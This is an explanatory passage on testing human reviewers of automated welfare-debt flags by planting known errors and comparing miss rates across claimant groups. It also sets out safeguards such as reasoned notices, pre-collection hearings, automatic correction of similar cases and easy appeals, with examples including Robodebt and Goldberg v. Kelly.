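Comparing override rates between groups can mislead too. Suppose a program flags 1,000 people born in the country as owing a debt, 50 of them wrongly, and 1,000 people born abroad, 150 of them wrongly. If reviewers cancel 50 false debts in each group, both override rates are 5%, but 100 people born abroad still have a false debt, compared with none of those born in the country.

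### Planting known errors

An office can avoid this problem by adding false flags of its own and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose a benefits office plants 200 false flags and reviewers catch 120. They have missed 80, a miss rate of 40%. The office then splits the result by group:

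| Claimant in the file | Planted | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| Born abroad | 100 | 45 | 55 | 55% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 80 | 40% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 30 percentage points. But the files of people born abroad might have been harder to check, for example because they contained foreign documents. To rule this out, the office could make two copies of each file that differ only in the claimant's place of birth and give them to different caseworkers. It should also check how many correct flags reviewers reject, since someone who rejected every flag would catch all 200 planted errors.

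Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, or reviewers will become unusually watchful. If the office planted an error in one of every 50 files, it would need 10,000 files to plant 200 errors. Twenty caseworkers who each review 30 files a day would finish them in about 17 working days. Each caseworker would see only about 10 planted errors, which is too few to judge an individual. Someone who missed four of 10 could have a true miss rate between about 12% and 74%.

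The files should describe fictional claimants, so that a missed error never produces a letter to a real person. Afterwards, the office can show caseworkers what they missed, which gives them the feedback their ordinary work lacks. It can also plant underpayments in unflagged files to measure omission errors.

Experiments have shown that planted errors can reveal who needs help. In the mammogram study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of moderately experienced readers from 81.3% to 24.8%, nearly as large a drop as beginners had. Testing benefits caseworkers in the same way is sensible, but the experiments don't show that regular tests would make them more accurate.

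### Protecting people when reviewers miss mistakes

Some safeguards can help a claimant even if the reviewer has confirmed a false debt. They differ in how much they ask of her:

| Safeguard | What the claimant must do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons | Read it and recognise the mistake | People who never open the letter |
| Human hearing before any cut or recovery | Take part | People who stay silent |
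| Automatic correction of similar cases | Nothing | Mistakes peculiar to one file |
| Easy appeal | Object in time | People who are afraid or too ill to object |
| Not using the system | Nothing | Mistakes that officials make without it |

The case for these safeguards rests mainly on argument and past failures, not on trials that measured how many wrongful decisions each one prevents.

A notice is useful because the claimant often knows something the office does not. It should state which months and records produced the figure, that a program flagged the case, and what evidence would change the result. With those details, rather than only "you have been overpaid", the woman with the false €1,400 debt could see that her employer had reported two months' wages as one.

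Hearing from a person before collecting money from them prevents harm that a refund cannot undo, such as eviction. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in Goldberg v. Kelly that states must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. In 1976, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court declined to require one before the government stops disability benefits. The hearing can be a phone call. If an office raises 4,000 debts a year and each call takes an hour with preparation, it would need two or three extra staff. It would also have to wait longer to collect genuine debts. It could make an exception if it had specific evidence that someone was hiding money.

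The official at the hearing can show automation bias too. She should calculate the debt from the payslips before she sees the program's figure. If the claimant does not respond, she should still read the file. Michigan's unemployment agency instead treated silence as an admission of fraud.

Automatic correction relies on software's tendency to repeat the same mistake in a recognisable form. Suppose 300 people have false debts because their employers combined two months' wages. If 10% appeal and half of them win, only 15 get their debts cancelled. If the first successful appeal led the office to find and recalculate every debt with the same pattern, all 300 could benefit. Under Robodebt, by contrast, a successful appeal helped only the person who brought it.

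People should be able to appeal by phone and submit new evidence, and debt recovery should be suspended until someone has decided the appeal. South Africa's grant appeals did not accept new evidence.

The last option is to stop using the system. Walter recommends testing human oversight separately for each high-risk use, by comparing the results with what would have happened without human intervention. If oversight fails to prevent harm, the law should not rely on it. An agency should also compare the system under human review with officials working without the system, separately for each group.

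Suppose a program wrongly flags 500 people born in the country and 500 born abroad each year, and reviewers miss its errors at the rates in the planted test. The reviewers would leave 125 people in the first group and 275 in the second with a false debt. Officials working without the program would leave 150 in each. If training cut the miss rates by a third, as it cut commission errors in Skitka's experiment, the total would fall from 400 to about 270, below the 300 without the program. But about 185 people born abroad would still have a false debt, 35 more than without the program.
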